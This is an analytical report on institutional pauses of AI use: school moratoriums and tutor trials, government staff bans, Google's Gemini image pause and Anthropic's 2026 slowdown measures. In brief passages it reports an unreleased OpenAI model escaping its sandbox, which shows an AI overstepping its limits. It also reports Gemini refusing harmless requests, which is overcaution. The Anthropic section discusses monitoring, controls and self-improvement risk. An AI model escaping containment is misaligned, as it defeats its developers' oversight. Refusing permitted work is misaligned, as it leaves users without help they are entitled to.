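Samuels promised at the press conference that the city would study the results with "real monitoring built in from day one". The district's policy page was more modest in late November, when *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* said the district "is developing a limited evaluation plan for the pilots". By then classes had been running for eleven weeks. Once a pilot has begun, evaluators can no longer test its pupils beforehand and must rely on existing grades and scores.

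The review of software had a similar gap. In September the city had announced an "exhaustive review" of every technology tool in its schools, covering ethics, safety, prior research and effects on teaching, and said it would bar any tool that was not critical to learning. In November the district's process still checked only privacy and data security, so a reading tutor could pass even if it did not help students learn to read. The district said it was committed to adding checks for algorithmic bias, fairness and effectiveness.

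The Technology in Schools Coalition, which the district was still forming in late November, is supposed to assess both the moratorium and the pilots. Its report is due in April 2027, about seven months after the start of school. New York State tests pupils in grades 3 to 8 in the spring, and the city usually publishes the results in the summer, so the coalition will have to write its recommendations without that year's results.

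The coalition of parents and teachers that had campaigned for the moratorium welcomed it but told Mills Rodrigo that it still lacked metrics for evaluating tools. Mamdani said officials would monitor each program, ask teachers, parents and pupils what was working, and base decisions on evidence instead of profit. These commitments don't specify whether the city will look at test scores, essays written without help, attendance or anything else, or how large a change would count.

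Even with good measures, the city would struggle to isolate the moratorium's effect. All its younger pupils stopped using AI at once, so none are left to compare them with. Comparing this year with last year won't work well either, because the city introduced screen-time limits on the same day. If reading scores rise, the cause might be less AI, fewer hours on tablets or something else. Los Angeles has the same problem, since its screen limits take effect during the same school year as its block.

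New York could compare its pupils with those in other districts of the state, who take the same tests, using the difference-in-differences method that economists applied to Italy. But officials admitted in June that they had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using. Suppose that one pupil in five had used AI regularly in class and that it had lowered their scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Removing it would raise the city's average by 0.02 standard deviations, far too little to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

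High schools offer a better chance of learning something, because some pupils there use the tools and most don't. But the pilot schools are hard to compare with the rest, because any high school may apply and officials decide case by case. Schools that apply probably have keener teachers and more spare time, and their pupils might do better with or without AI. Los Angeles has no pilots, so its committee will have to rely on experts, parents, pupils and research from elsewhere.

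### Three trials of AI tutors

Researchers can deal with the problem of keener schools by assigning tools at random. Three teams reported randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026, each with a different result.

In June, Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The company equated it to more than a year of typical progress, though that depends on how much pupils there normally learn in a year. Stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor may widen gaps within a class.

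*One Click Away*, published by Oreopoulos and Low in August, reports a trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils used Khan Academy, a website with free lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor built in. They rarely used the tutor, and their gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it.

The third trial, which Liu and colleagues published in October as *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, involved 30 instructors at a US university and compared sections of the same course with and without access to an AI tutor. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

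| Trial | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Pupils in Sierra Leone, with teachers leading, for eight weeks | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026 | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, October 2026 | 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

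The trials tested different tools on different people, so their results don't contradict each other. A district can learn from them mostly how to design its own evaluation. The Tennessee trial measured the effect of offering a tutor, which is what a school board decides on, and found that the offer does little if pupils ignore it. Any evaluation in New York should therefore record each pupil's minutes with a tool as well as their scores.

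Results also depend on which outcome evaluators measure. A pupil may do better on exercises with an AI tutor but worse in an exam without it, so evaluators should test pupils with the AI switched off. Students care about final grades, which Liu and colleagues used, but these mix exams with coursework and depend on how an instructor marks. The Sierra Leone trial lasted eight weeks, which is too short to detect the slow loss of skills that worries many New York parents.

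Mamdani would presumably discount the Sierra Leone result because Google tested its own product. That is a fair reason for caution, but the result is still worth considering because random assignment stops a company from easily making its tool look better by choosing favourable classes. The company still chooses where to run a trial and what to measure. The Tennessee schools are a closer match for New York's moratorium, which also covers middle schools. That trial supports the mayor's view that nobody has shown much benefit at that age, but it found no sign that the tutor did harm.

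New York could still run its own trial in high schools. If more classes want a tool than the district can supervise, it could choose classes by lottery and give the rest the tool a year later. The pilots may be big enough. Fifty thousand pupils would fill about 2,000 classes of 25, or 400 for each of the five tools if schools split evenly among them. If 400 classes using one tool were compared with 400 on its waiting list, and 15 per cent of the variation in scores lay between classes, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations.

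Fifty thousand is the maximum, however, and the pilots may be much smaller. With 40 classes in each group, the same trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.27 standard deviations or more, so it would probably miss most realistic benefits and harms. At 15 minutes a week, a pupil would also spend only about nine hours with Quill in a 36-week school year. A result of "no significant difference" from a small trial with so little use would be nearly worthless as evidence, though both sides of the debate would probably cite it.

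The moratorium rules out such a trial for younger pupils in New York. The city could have exempted a few dozen middle school classes for research, chosen by lot and with parents' consent. Many parents would have objected, and most people would agree with them about six-year-olds. But Mamdani wants to know whether AI helps children in elementary and middle school, and without any exemption, his own schools cannot help answer that question this year.

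### What would end the pauses

A reporter asked Mamdani why he had chosen one year when campaigners wanted two. He replied that a year gave the city time to evaluate the results. He said officials would extend or amend the policy if they found they needed to, but he did not say what findings would lead them to do either.

The evidence will most likely be inconclusive, which will make it hard to decide whether to extend the moratorium. Mamdani's main argument was that nobody independent had shown a benefit for young children, and by that standard the moratorium should continue until somebody does. But he also called it "a finite one-year policy", which suggests that it lapses in the summer of 2027 unless the city acts. The city has not decided whether supporters of AI in schools must show that it helps or supporters of the moratorium must justify extending it.

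Los Angeles has set a procedure for deciding on future AI use, but no standard. Its committee is to recommend guardrails for future use, which suggests that the members expect AI to return in some form. Gonez said the full board could vote on the guardrails next year, which would at least give the board the public decision it did not get in September.

Political pressure may decide the policy in both cities before any study can. In 2023 the pressure was to restore access, since Banks and others feared that pupils would miss out on a technology they would need at work. By 2026 the best-organised groups wanted longer pauses. Candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge to support a three-year pause, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Fairplay, the children's advocacy group that published *Welcoming LA Schools' Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices*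 (2026), was campaigning for a five-year national ban. But LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found mixed reactions to the Los Angeles block among education experts and pupils.

Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if either district tries to reverse its policy as it did in 2023. A chancellor who wanted to bring AI back would need more than an essay this time. Trial results might persuade sceptical parents, but they take at least a school year to collect. New York would have to design a trial by the summer of 2027 to have results in 2028, a year after the moratorium is due to end.

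## Government offices that stopped staff use

In 2023 and 2024, Maine's state government, the U.S. Space Force and the U.S. House of Representatives stopped their staff from using generative AI. They worried that staff might give away private information, whereas school districts had worried mostly about what pupils would fail to learn. Government employees handle tax returns, medical claims and personnel files, and pasting one of these records into a public chatbot sends it to a private company.

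None of the three offices reported a leak of its own. They acted on a suspicion and said they would investigate, but none appears to have published test results.

### Maine stops first and assesses later

On 21 June 2023, MaineIT barred employees in Maine's executive branch from using generative AI for any state business or on any device connected to the state's network, effective immediately. MaineIT supports about 11,000 executive branch employees, according to its *Annual Report* (2024). Its *Cybersecurity Directive 2023-03* (2023) imposed the moratorium for at least six months and let departments apply for exceptions. In *Maine CISO on the State’s Six-Month Generative AI ‘Pause’*, Lohrmann (2023) wrote that he knew of no other state that had done this.

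The state paused use because the technology was spreading so quickly. Nathan Willigar, the state's chief information security officer, told Lohrmann that companies were rushing out AI products and that state and local governments faced growing demands to adopt them. He wanted time for "due diligence".

MaineIT warned that chatbots could expose confidential data or give biased and false answers, and that criminals could use them to write malware and convincing phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or installing harmful software. A moratorium on staff use could not stop criminals from using ChatGPT. MaineIT also said the "complete risk" of the technology was unknown and promised a "holistic risk assessment" during the moratorium.

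With TikTok, MaineIT had done the assessment first. After the federal government banned the video app from federal devices in December 2022, MaineIT assessed which products endangered the state's network, then ordered employees to remove TikTok in January 2023, according to its *Annual Report* (2023). Willigar told Lohrmann that MaineIT issued the order because of well-documented national security risks. With generative AI, MaineIT stopped the use of a whole category of software to find out how dangerous it was, so the assessment mattered much more.

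### Would six months change anything?

Brandon Pugh, who worked on cybersecurity at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that Maine's pause would help. In StateScoop's *Maine taps brakes on ChatGPT use*, he accepted that there were privacy and security problems to solve but questioned "how much is going to be different in six months". He said good frameworks for managing AI risk already existed, including one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. He suggested that the state could let staff use chatbots to work faster but forbid them to enter citizens' private information.

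The policy that replaced the moratorium supports much of his criticism. MaineIT named two of the sources for its principles, the NIST framework of January 2023 and a White House document of October 2022. Both were available before the moratorium began, and MaineIT had cited the NIST framework in the directive itself. The policy also contains a stricter form of the rule Pugh had suggested.

In August 2023 OpenAI began selling a version of ChatGPT for organisations and promised not to train on their data, which made it easier to allow chatbots without giving up control of what staff typed. A state can follow such changes without a moratorium, however, and MaineIT had told StateScoop that it was waiting for federal and state rules.

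### What became of the risk assessment

Lohrmann asked Willigar what MaineIT was doing to test the technology. Willigar said his office was reviewing federal guidance and best practices as they emerged, as part of its internal risk assessment. He did not mention anyone trying out a chatbot. He expected to finish within six months unless the office needed more time.

At the end of 2023, MaineIT still described its promised AI risk assessment as under way. It had set up a task force to write a framework for adopting AI, along with policy oversight and risk management practices. It had also hired a risk management officer for all of the state's information systems, and an outside security company was helping the officer develop a strategy. MaineIT wrote that it needed more resources before its risk management would be fully working. So for at least part of the moratorium, MaineIT was still building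 its capacity to assess risk in general.

MaineIT then issued Directive 2024-01, which extended the moratorium by three months to allow for a risk assessment, almost the same reason it had given in June 2023. Together with the annual report, the repeated reason suggests that the assessment was far from complete after six months, though MaineIT may have copied the wording without much thought.

The fullest description of what MaineIT assessed came later from Sharon Huntley, a spokeswoman for its parent department. She said the state had conducted risk assessments focused on security and privacy threats, examined possible bias and ethical problems, and reviewed federal guidance. MaineIT does not appear to have published any of this. There is no public list of the products it examined, and no sign that it measured how often a chatbot made mistakes in the kind of work state employees do.

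MaineIT could have run such a test during the moratorium. It controlled the exceptions, so it could have given a dozen employees access and limited them to documents that were already public, so that no confidential data left the state. They could have asked a chatbot to summarise 200 published reports, for example, and compared the summaries with the originals. MaineIT could reasonably learn about privacy law by reading guidance, but it could not learn that way whether a chatbot would misstate the rules for a fishing licence.

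It is also unclear when the moratorium ended. A nine-month moratorium from June 2023 would have ended in March 2024, and Huntley said the review had led to principles and a policy on acceptable use by early 2024. But MaineIT's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* is dated 19 July 2024 and supersedes the moratorium of 21 June 2023. If the moratorium remained in force until then, it lasted almost 13 months. MaineIT also wrote in the policy that the risks to privacy, security and the state's workforce were "just beginning to be understood", a position little changed from the original directive.

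### How a tool gets approved in Maine

The new policy kept much of the moratorium in place. During the moratorium, staff could use only chatbots that MaineIT had already approved or tools for which they had an exception. Under the policy, they can use only the tools and purposes on a list that MaineIT maintains. The main difference is that there is now a regular process for adding new tools to the list.

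MaineIT's architecture and policy team vets each new product before anyone may use it. The chief information security officer determines how risky an AI tool is, and the chief information officer is responsible for the policy and interprets it. Companies that build software for the state have to declare any use of generative AI, especially what data went into it, and undergo a risk assessment before they get the contract.

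Under the policy's six principles, a tool should be reliable, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair. MaineIT set no thresholds, such as a maximum error rate, so two reviewers could apply the principles to the same chatbot and disagree. Under one principle, staff should be able to trace a tool's output to particular parts of its training data "when necessary". This was generally not possible with the chatbots of 2024, so MaineIT would have had to reject nearly all of them if it had enforced the principle strictly.

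The decision seems to depend mostly on the sensitivity of the data at risk, which Huntley called "a key concern." She said the state limits AI to low-risk information. She also said MaineIT checks whether a product has controls against false answers, but did not explain how it does this.

### What staff have to do afterwards

MaineIT approves tools without publishing any measure of their accuracy, so it relies on employees to catch mistakes. Under the policy as first issued, a suitable person at the agency must check every AI output for accuracy, appropriateness, privacy and security before anyone acts on it or sends it out. More senior staff should check more important content. Staff may not use AI to make a final decision, rely on it as their only source, or let it write an entire official statement.

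When a tool produces a large batch of outputs, an expert at the agency can check a sample instead of every output. The policy calls for "appropriate statistical sampling techniques" but leaves the sample size and the tolerable error rate to the expert. These choices matter because a batch can contain many errors even when the sample has none, as with the hospital's discharge letters. An agency that found no mistakes in a random 100 of 3,000 summaries could still have about 90 wrong ones.

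Staff must also disclose AI's help in many documents. MaineIT's rules cover eight types of document and depend on how much of the text AI contributes. A supervisor must approve each type of use.

| | Proofreading | First draft, less than 25% AI | About 50% AI | More than 75% AI, edited by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Allowed | Must disclose | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Public web page | Allowed | Must disclose | Must disclose | Not allowed |
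| Source code | Allowed | Allowed | Must disclose | Not allowed |
| Email | Allowed | Allowed | Must disclose | Must disclose |

The rules rightly become stricter as the audience grows, but the percentages are hard to apply. An employee who has a chatbot draft a press release and then rewrites most of the sentences could honestly put AI's share at 20 per cent or at 80. The release would be acceptable at 20 per cent, but at 80 it would be a breach, for which the policy allows discipline up to dismissal.

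MaineIT made one exception to its rule that nobody may use an output without review. In an emergency, staff can publish an AI translation before anyone has checked it, as long as they add a notice explaining this and have it checked as soon as possible. The exception is sensible because people who don't read English may need a flood warning before a translator is available.

The policy is weakest on software the state already uses. If a company adds generative AI to a product that MaineIT has already approved, the product stays approved unless the chief information officer or the security chief withdraws approval. Agencies must tell MaineIT about relevant changes, and existing tools need a review at least once a year. A word processor could therefore gain a chatbot in an update and keep it for months before anyone assessed it. Much of the AI that New York's schools switched off in 2026 had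 arrived the same way.

### A list the public cannot see

MaineIT keeps its list of approved tools on an internal web page. Residents cannot look up which tools the state has approved or why, though they may learn from a disclosure that AI helped write a particular document. The standard disclosure wording includes the tool's name.

A bill introduced in March 2025 would have required MaineIT to maintain a list of approved AI software and ensure that the state used it. The bill died that June, according to BillTrack50's *ME LD872* (2025). In October 2025 the Maine AI Task Force (2025), which the governor had created to advise on AI across the state, recommended that Maine publish which AI tools the government uses, for what purposes and with what safeguards. It suggested a public register that could include any evaluations. Such a register could show whether MaineIT has tested any AI tools,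 which outsiders cannot currently tell.

Training has also taken a long time. In July 2023 Willigar said MaineIT would assess what training employees needed to use AI. In February 2026 Elaine Clark, who heads MaineIT's parent department, asked legislators for $1 million to train state employees over two years (Clark, 2026, *Testimony of Elaine Clark, Commissioner*). That is about $90 for each of the 11,000 employees. The request came 19 months after a policy that depends on those employees to recognise a chatbot's mistakes.

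### The Space Force's "strategic pause"

The US Space Force is the military service responsible for satellites and other operations in space. In a memo dated 29 September 2023, its chief technology and innovation officer, Lisa Costa, told staff not to put government data into web-based generative AI tools. She also barred them from using the tools on government systems without specific approval. An officer who used a personal laptop to ask ChatGPT about a published physics paper would apparently have broken neither rule.

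Stars and Stripes reported that Costa cited concerns about cybersecurity, data handling and procurement requirements but did not elaborate. She expected the technology to "revolutionize our workforce". A spokeswoman, Major Tanya Downsworth, described the memo as a temporary pause to work out how to use AI while protecting data. She added that the service would look at ways to manage the risks and encourage pilot programmes to gather data for its decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*. Costa planned to issue new guidance within 30 days.

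About 500 Guardians, as members of the Space Force are called, had been using Ask Sage, a paid service that gives government users access to several companies' models. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, had been chief software officer for the Air Force and the Space Force. He said that Ask Sage met the government's security requirements and that Guardians had used it for six months without a reported security incident. He warned that the pause would put the United States "years behind China".

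Chaillan was selling the product, so his claims need some caution. Six months without a reported incident among 500 users is weak evidence of safety, since a leak might go unnoticed. He described people using Ask Sage to ease the burden of writing reports, which is useful but unlikely to decide a contest with China. His point about consistency was stronger, because 6,500 people in the Air Force, which belongs to the same department as the Space Force, kept using Ask Sage. A Pentagon spokesman had said in July that the services could temporarily authorise it for unclassified information that the public was allowed to see.

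Because of this difference, the department could have compared security incidents, or the time staff spent on routine reports, between Air Force and Space Force offices doing similar work, but there is no sign that it did.

The promised guidance does not appear to be public, and neither does any order ending the pause. But Guardians had a replacement by June 2024, a little over eight months after the memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory and the department's chief information officer launched NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the military's own unclassified network. They offered it to Guardians as well as to Air Force staff and contractors, while the department kept looking at commercial products. In *NIPRGPT*, Shaw announced the chatbot to staff at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California as a way to experiment with generative AI safely.

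Keeping the chatbot on a government network dealt with Costa's concern about data, but it didn't make the chatbot's answers more accurate. Seth Whitworth, a senior Space Force official, later recalled a "fear that data would leak" and "a whole lot of unknowns". *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also attributed the pause to alarm that Guardians were using tools without rigorous testing or proof of their reliability. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson had likewise questioned whether the answers were valid and where they came from. The department made NIPRGPT available as an experiment, so staff were to find out how useful and reliable it was by using it.

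### The House blocks Copilot, then buys it

In March 2024 Catherine Szpindor, the chief administrative officer of the House of Representatives, told congressional offices their staff could not use Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into Windows and Microsoft's office software. According to Axios, the House's cybersecurity office had concluded that Copilot could leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. Szpindor's office said it would remove Copilot from the House's Windows devices and block it there.

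In June 2023, the House had allowed offices to try the paid version of ChatGPT, but only for research and evaluation, with its privacy settings on and without sensitive data. The free version remained off limits. So the House already distinguished between versions of a product by how they handled data when Copilot arrived.

It made the same distinction with Copilot, blocking the commercial version. Szpindor's office said it would evaluate a government version once Microsoft offered one. Microsoft replied that it recognised governments' stricter security requirements and planned to deliver tools later that year that would meet them.

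In September 2025, about 18 months after the block, House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would adopt Copilot and give up to 6,000 staff access for a year. This version came with stronger legal and data protections, which addressed the original objection at least in principle. Neither the House nor Microsoft appears to have published the contract terms or the results of an evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether House technicians monitored where Copilot sent data or accepted Microsoft's description. There is also no public record of a test of whether Copilot summarises bills correctly. An incorrect summary could embarrass a member of Congress even if no data leaked.

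### Did staff carry on with their own accounts?

Chaillan argued that the Space Force's pause would make its data less safe, because Guardians who could not use AI on government equipment would turn to personal devices and accounts, which the service cannot monitor. This is a serious objection to any workplace ban. An employee who pastes a report into ChatGPT at home exposes it as much as one who does so in the office, and the employer is less likely to notice.

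There is little evidence that this happened. Chaillan claimed that people had created personal accounts but gave no number. He also said some Defense Department users paid Ask Sage's $30 monthly fee themselves. That shows how much they valued the tool, but the department as a whole had not banned it, so they were not necessarily breaking a rule. In Maine, a spokesperson did not tell StateScoop whether any agency had been using generative AI before the moratorium, and MaineIT does not seem to have published a figure since. No count for House staff appears to be public either.

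Some employees probably used chatbots anyway. Many Italians looked for ways around the block on ChatGPT in 2023, and government employees could avoid a workplace block without a VPN by using their own smartphones. Maine's moratorium covered all state business, so using a chatbot for work on a private phone would have broken the rules. But MaineIT had almost no way of detecting this unless the phone was connected to the state's network.

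MaineIT reported that its firewall recorded 154.2 million attacks and probes in 2024. If its records also showed which websites staff visited, MaineIT could have counted visits to chatbots before and after June 2023 to see how many people the moratorium affected. An anonymous survey could have covered chatbot use on private phones, though people tend to under-report what could get them disciplined.

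The 2024 policy lets employees use approved AI tools, which probably reduces secret use more than a stricter ban would. Those who use an approved public chatbot must register with their state email address, use that account only for work, and turn off data sharing and chat history. These rules protect data better than a ban that people ignore, but only if the approved tools are good enough that staff don't prefer the ones on their phones.

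### Policy, private network or new product

How an institution described the problem largely determined what could end its pause. The House objected that one version of Copilot could send data to unapproved cloud services. Microsoft could fix that, and House technicians could in principle check the fix, but the House depended on Microsoft's timetable.

The Space Force depended less on suppliers because its department could put a chatbot on a network it controlled. This took about eight months, compared with the 30 days Costa had planned for guidance. Guidance alone might have been quicker, but it would have left Guardians without a tool that addressed her concerns about data.

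Maine stopped staff use of generative AI because its risks were unknown, and no single finding could settle that. MaineIT was able to finish a policy, however. A written policy is the easiest of these exit conditions to meet because an institution can write sensible rules without anyone else's cooperation and without testing any products. Finishing a policy is therefore a poor sign that the risks are better understood, although it may give staff better rules than they had before.

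## Developers that paused their own systems

A developer that pauses its own AI system can test it more thoroughly than any regulator, school or employer, and can change it without anyone's cooperation. But the developer loses money by waiting, and it usually decides for itself when it has done enough. In 2024, after users found an embarrassing fault, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people for six months. In November 2026 Anthropic announced three measures to slow its own work, although it said nothing had gone wrong.

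### Google's pause on pictures of people

Google added image generation to Gemini in early February 2024, and within three weeks users were sharing historically inaccurate images it had made. When they asked for German soldiers of 1943, Gemini sometimes showed a Black man or an Asian woman in uniform. It also showed women as US senators in the 1800s, although no woman sat in the Senate until 1922. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. The chatbot could still answer questions and draw landscapes or animals.

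Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained the cause in a company blog post the next day. Image models often repeat the stereotypes in their training pictures, for example by drawing nearly every doctor as a white man. Google had therefore tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests that clearly should not show a range. The model had also come to refuse more requests than Google intended, including some harmless ones.

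Fixing one of these faults could easily make another worse. Removing the tuning would have corrected the images of soldiers but brought back the stereotypes. A good test therefore had to include both general requests, where variety is welcome, and historical ones, where it is often inaccurate, and count refusals of each. Google could have written such a test quickly, since users had already published many of the requests that went wrong.

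Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back. On 26 February Demis Hassabis, head of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said he hoped to restore it within a few weeks. On 28 August, 27 weeks after the pause, Google announced that Gemini would make pictures of people again, using a new image model, Imagen 3. Paying subscribers got the feature first, and only in English.

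Google said it had improved its evaluation sets, the standard requests it uses for testing, and had run red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke failures. It does not appear to have published how often Gemini got history wrong before or after the pause. When the feature returned, Gemini would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of children, or very violent or sexual scenes. These limits are sensible protection against deepfakes and abuse, but they have little to do with historical errors like those in the pictures of soldiers from 1943.

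Subscribers could at least repeat the requests from February and check whether Google had fixed the fault. The pause also caused little disruption, because hardly anyone depended on a feature that was three weeks old. That may be why Google could take the time to replace the whole image model, though it had first hoped for a quick repair.

### Three measures at Anthropic

By 2026 developers were also pausing the training of new models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI had a specific failure to investigate, because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed-off computer environment where developers test models.

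In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His second essay, published on 30 November, described the measures Anthropic was taking in response. One of them concerns capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable rather than safer.

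| | Training delay | Release pause | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | To improve security and alignment before training a stronger model | Filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | To stop a new model from speeding up work on its successor straight away |
| Scope | Pretraining of the next model | General release of new frontier models | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research |
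| What continues | Smaller-scale research and the sale of existing models | The sale of existing models | Capabilities research with older models |
| Exit condition | At least six weeks, and enough progress on safety and security | Better filters | 14 days |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody has to, once the count has begun |
| Can an outsider check? | Only with access to the company | Partly, after a release | Only with access to the company |

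### The delay in training

In pretraining, a developer's software has a new model predict each next word, or part of a word, in enormous amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the right answers more likely. Over trillions of predictions, the model acquires grammar, facts and much of its ability to reason. Later stages of training teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

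Anthropic moved this first stage from November to January, mainly to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. The timing makes most sense for security, because a company cannot take back stolen weights and there is nothing to steal before pretraining begins. Alignment is harder to work on in advance, because Anthropic has to test better methods on its older models and hope they work on a stronger one.

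Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That number doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain, and a thief might need only one that hasn't been fixed.

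Amodei denied that an incident had caused the delay, but Nolan noted that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread the previous weekend. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown. The delay predated the rumours, since an Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned it on 24 November to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

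Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It does not appear to have published what would satisfy it, such as a security test in which outside attackers must fail. In the hospital example, everyone would know if the pharmacists missed their target of one bad letter in a hundred. Without a published target, Anthropic can start training in January and sincerely say that it has made enough progress, and outsiders can't check whether it has.

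CyberScoop reported that Anthropic has given staff from METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". They could learn more than other outsiders by looking at training schedules and asking whether engineers considered the security work finished. But they have no veto, and the public will learn only what they are free to publish.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought Anthropic was unlikely to be faking the delay, because an employee would probably expose a false announcement. That is a reasonable argument against an outright lie, but it does less to rule out a natural gap between training runs, which Anthropic could truthfully call a delay.

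### Why six weeks may amount to two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) reported the result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the day after the essay appeared. The median was only two to three days, which is 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks. The forecasters thought their model slightly underestimated the effect.

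The figure is low mainly because research and development continue. A model's abilities depend on its training methods and computing power as well as the date its training begins. If Anthropic's researchers find a more efficient way to train in December, the run that starts in January will use it and may produce a better model than a November run would have. Later models may hardly be delayed. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the delayed model would have given its researchers in the meantime.

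Amodei expects to lose more than that. In a footnote quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), he wrote that continuing smaller-scale research would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Both estimates could be right, because he seems to have had Anthropic's own schedule in mind, while the forecasters estimated when AI would become dangerous. A model can reach customers a month late without much changing when a later model becomes dangerous.

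The forecast depends on assumptions about how research speeds up once AI does more of it, and nobody has yet been able to test these well. A delay estimated at two days could turn out to be ten, but it would have to be many times longer than estimated to give the world much more time to prepare.

The better argument for the delay is the work Anthropic does during the six weeks. If its engineers fix a security flaw that someone would have used to steal the weights, that is worth far more than three days. The staff transfers may also matter more than the delay, because dozens of the people who moved are due to stay in safety work indefinitely.

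Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic, which he calls a "race to the top". He wrote, for example, that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. A delay could have the same effect, and it would show competitors that a company can afford one. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, but they had been listed for less than two weeks and were already volatile. Investors may also simply have concluded that a six-week delay would cost the company little.

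### Why not stop for longer?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stops for a year would probably lose its place at the frontier. RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, explained why someone in Amodei's position might refuse to stop. In this example, Anthropic believes that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds the most powerful AI, but only 60 per cent if a competitor does. Stopping alone would leave the chance at 60 per cent, while continuing with an even chance of building it first would raise the overall chance to 70 per cent.

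This argument leaves out how Anthropic affects its competitors' speed. Suppose its racing makes them hurry, lowering their chance of a good outcome from 60 to 50 per cent. Racing then still raises the overall chance of a good outcome to 65 per cent if Anthropic has an even chance of winning, but lowers it to 57.5 per cent if Anthropic has one chance in four. All these numbers are guesses, and the first two come from the company's view of its own virtues. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall.

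Lifland and his colleagues would stop AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. They expect that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If they are right, no single company could pause for long enough, and a pause would at most make an agreement somewhat easier to reach.

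### The pause on releases

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard it believes more capable models require. A classifier can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. If users sent a model 10 million requests a day and 100 were harmful, a classifier that caught 95 per cent of the harmful requests would miss five a day. If it also blocked one harmless request in a thousand, it would turn away about 10,000 a day. Anthropic could catch more harmful requests by making the classifier stricter, but this would annoy many more customers. A stronger model makes this choice harder because each missed request can do more damage.

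The exit condition is more specific than the one for training because Anthropic can measure both kinds of error, but it has not said which error rates it would accept. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test the classifiers to some extent by sending it requests that it ought to refuse. Before then, they have to rely on Anthropic and its internal evaluators.

The dates of the pause are unclear. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei wrote in his essay that the company had "recently" paused releases and pushed back some launches. The pause may have delayed those two models, or it may have begun after their release. In October, Amodei said the company had held back an earlier Mythos model for four months, according to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026).

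Anthropic also delayed full use of one frontier model by its own staff while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Developers worry about misuse by customers and about what a model might do on its own once it has access to a company's computers. Customer misuse cannot have been the reason for this delay, because no customer had the model.

### Fourteen days before a model helps to build the next

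Developers increasingly use their models to do AI research. Earlier in November METR, which had also reviewed Anthropic's risk report, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Each better model can speed up work on the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor without human involvement, but might soon be able to.

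As an experiment, Anthropic will keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for its first 14 days. During that time it can test the model while its researchers continue working with older ones. The pause ends after a fixed time, as it does at the hospital that brings its chatbot back on day 91. If testers find something alarming on day 13, the 14-day rule does not itself require Anthropic to act, though the company could still decide to hold the model back.

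Lifland's group rates this measure above the training delay because Anthropic would repeat it with every model. Each model would start helping with its successor later, and these delays would add up. The group estimated the effect on two milestones, assuming the delays continued throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development.

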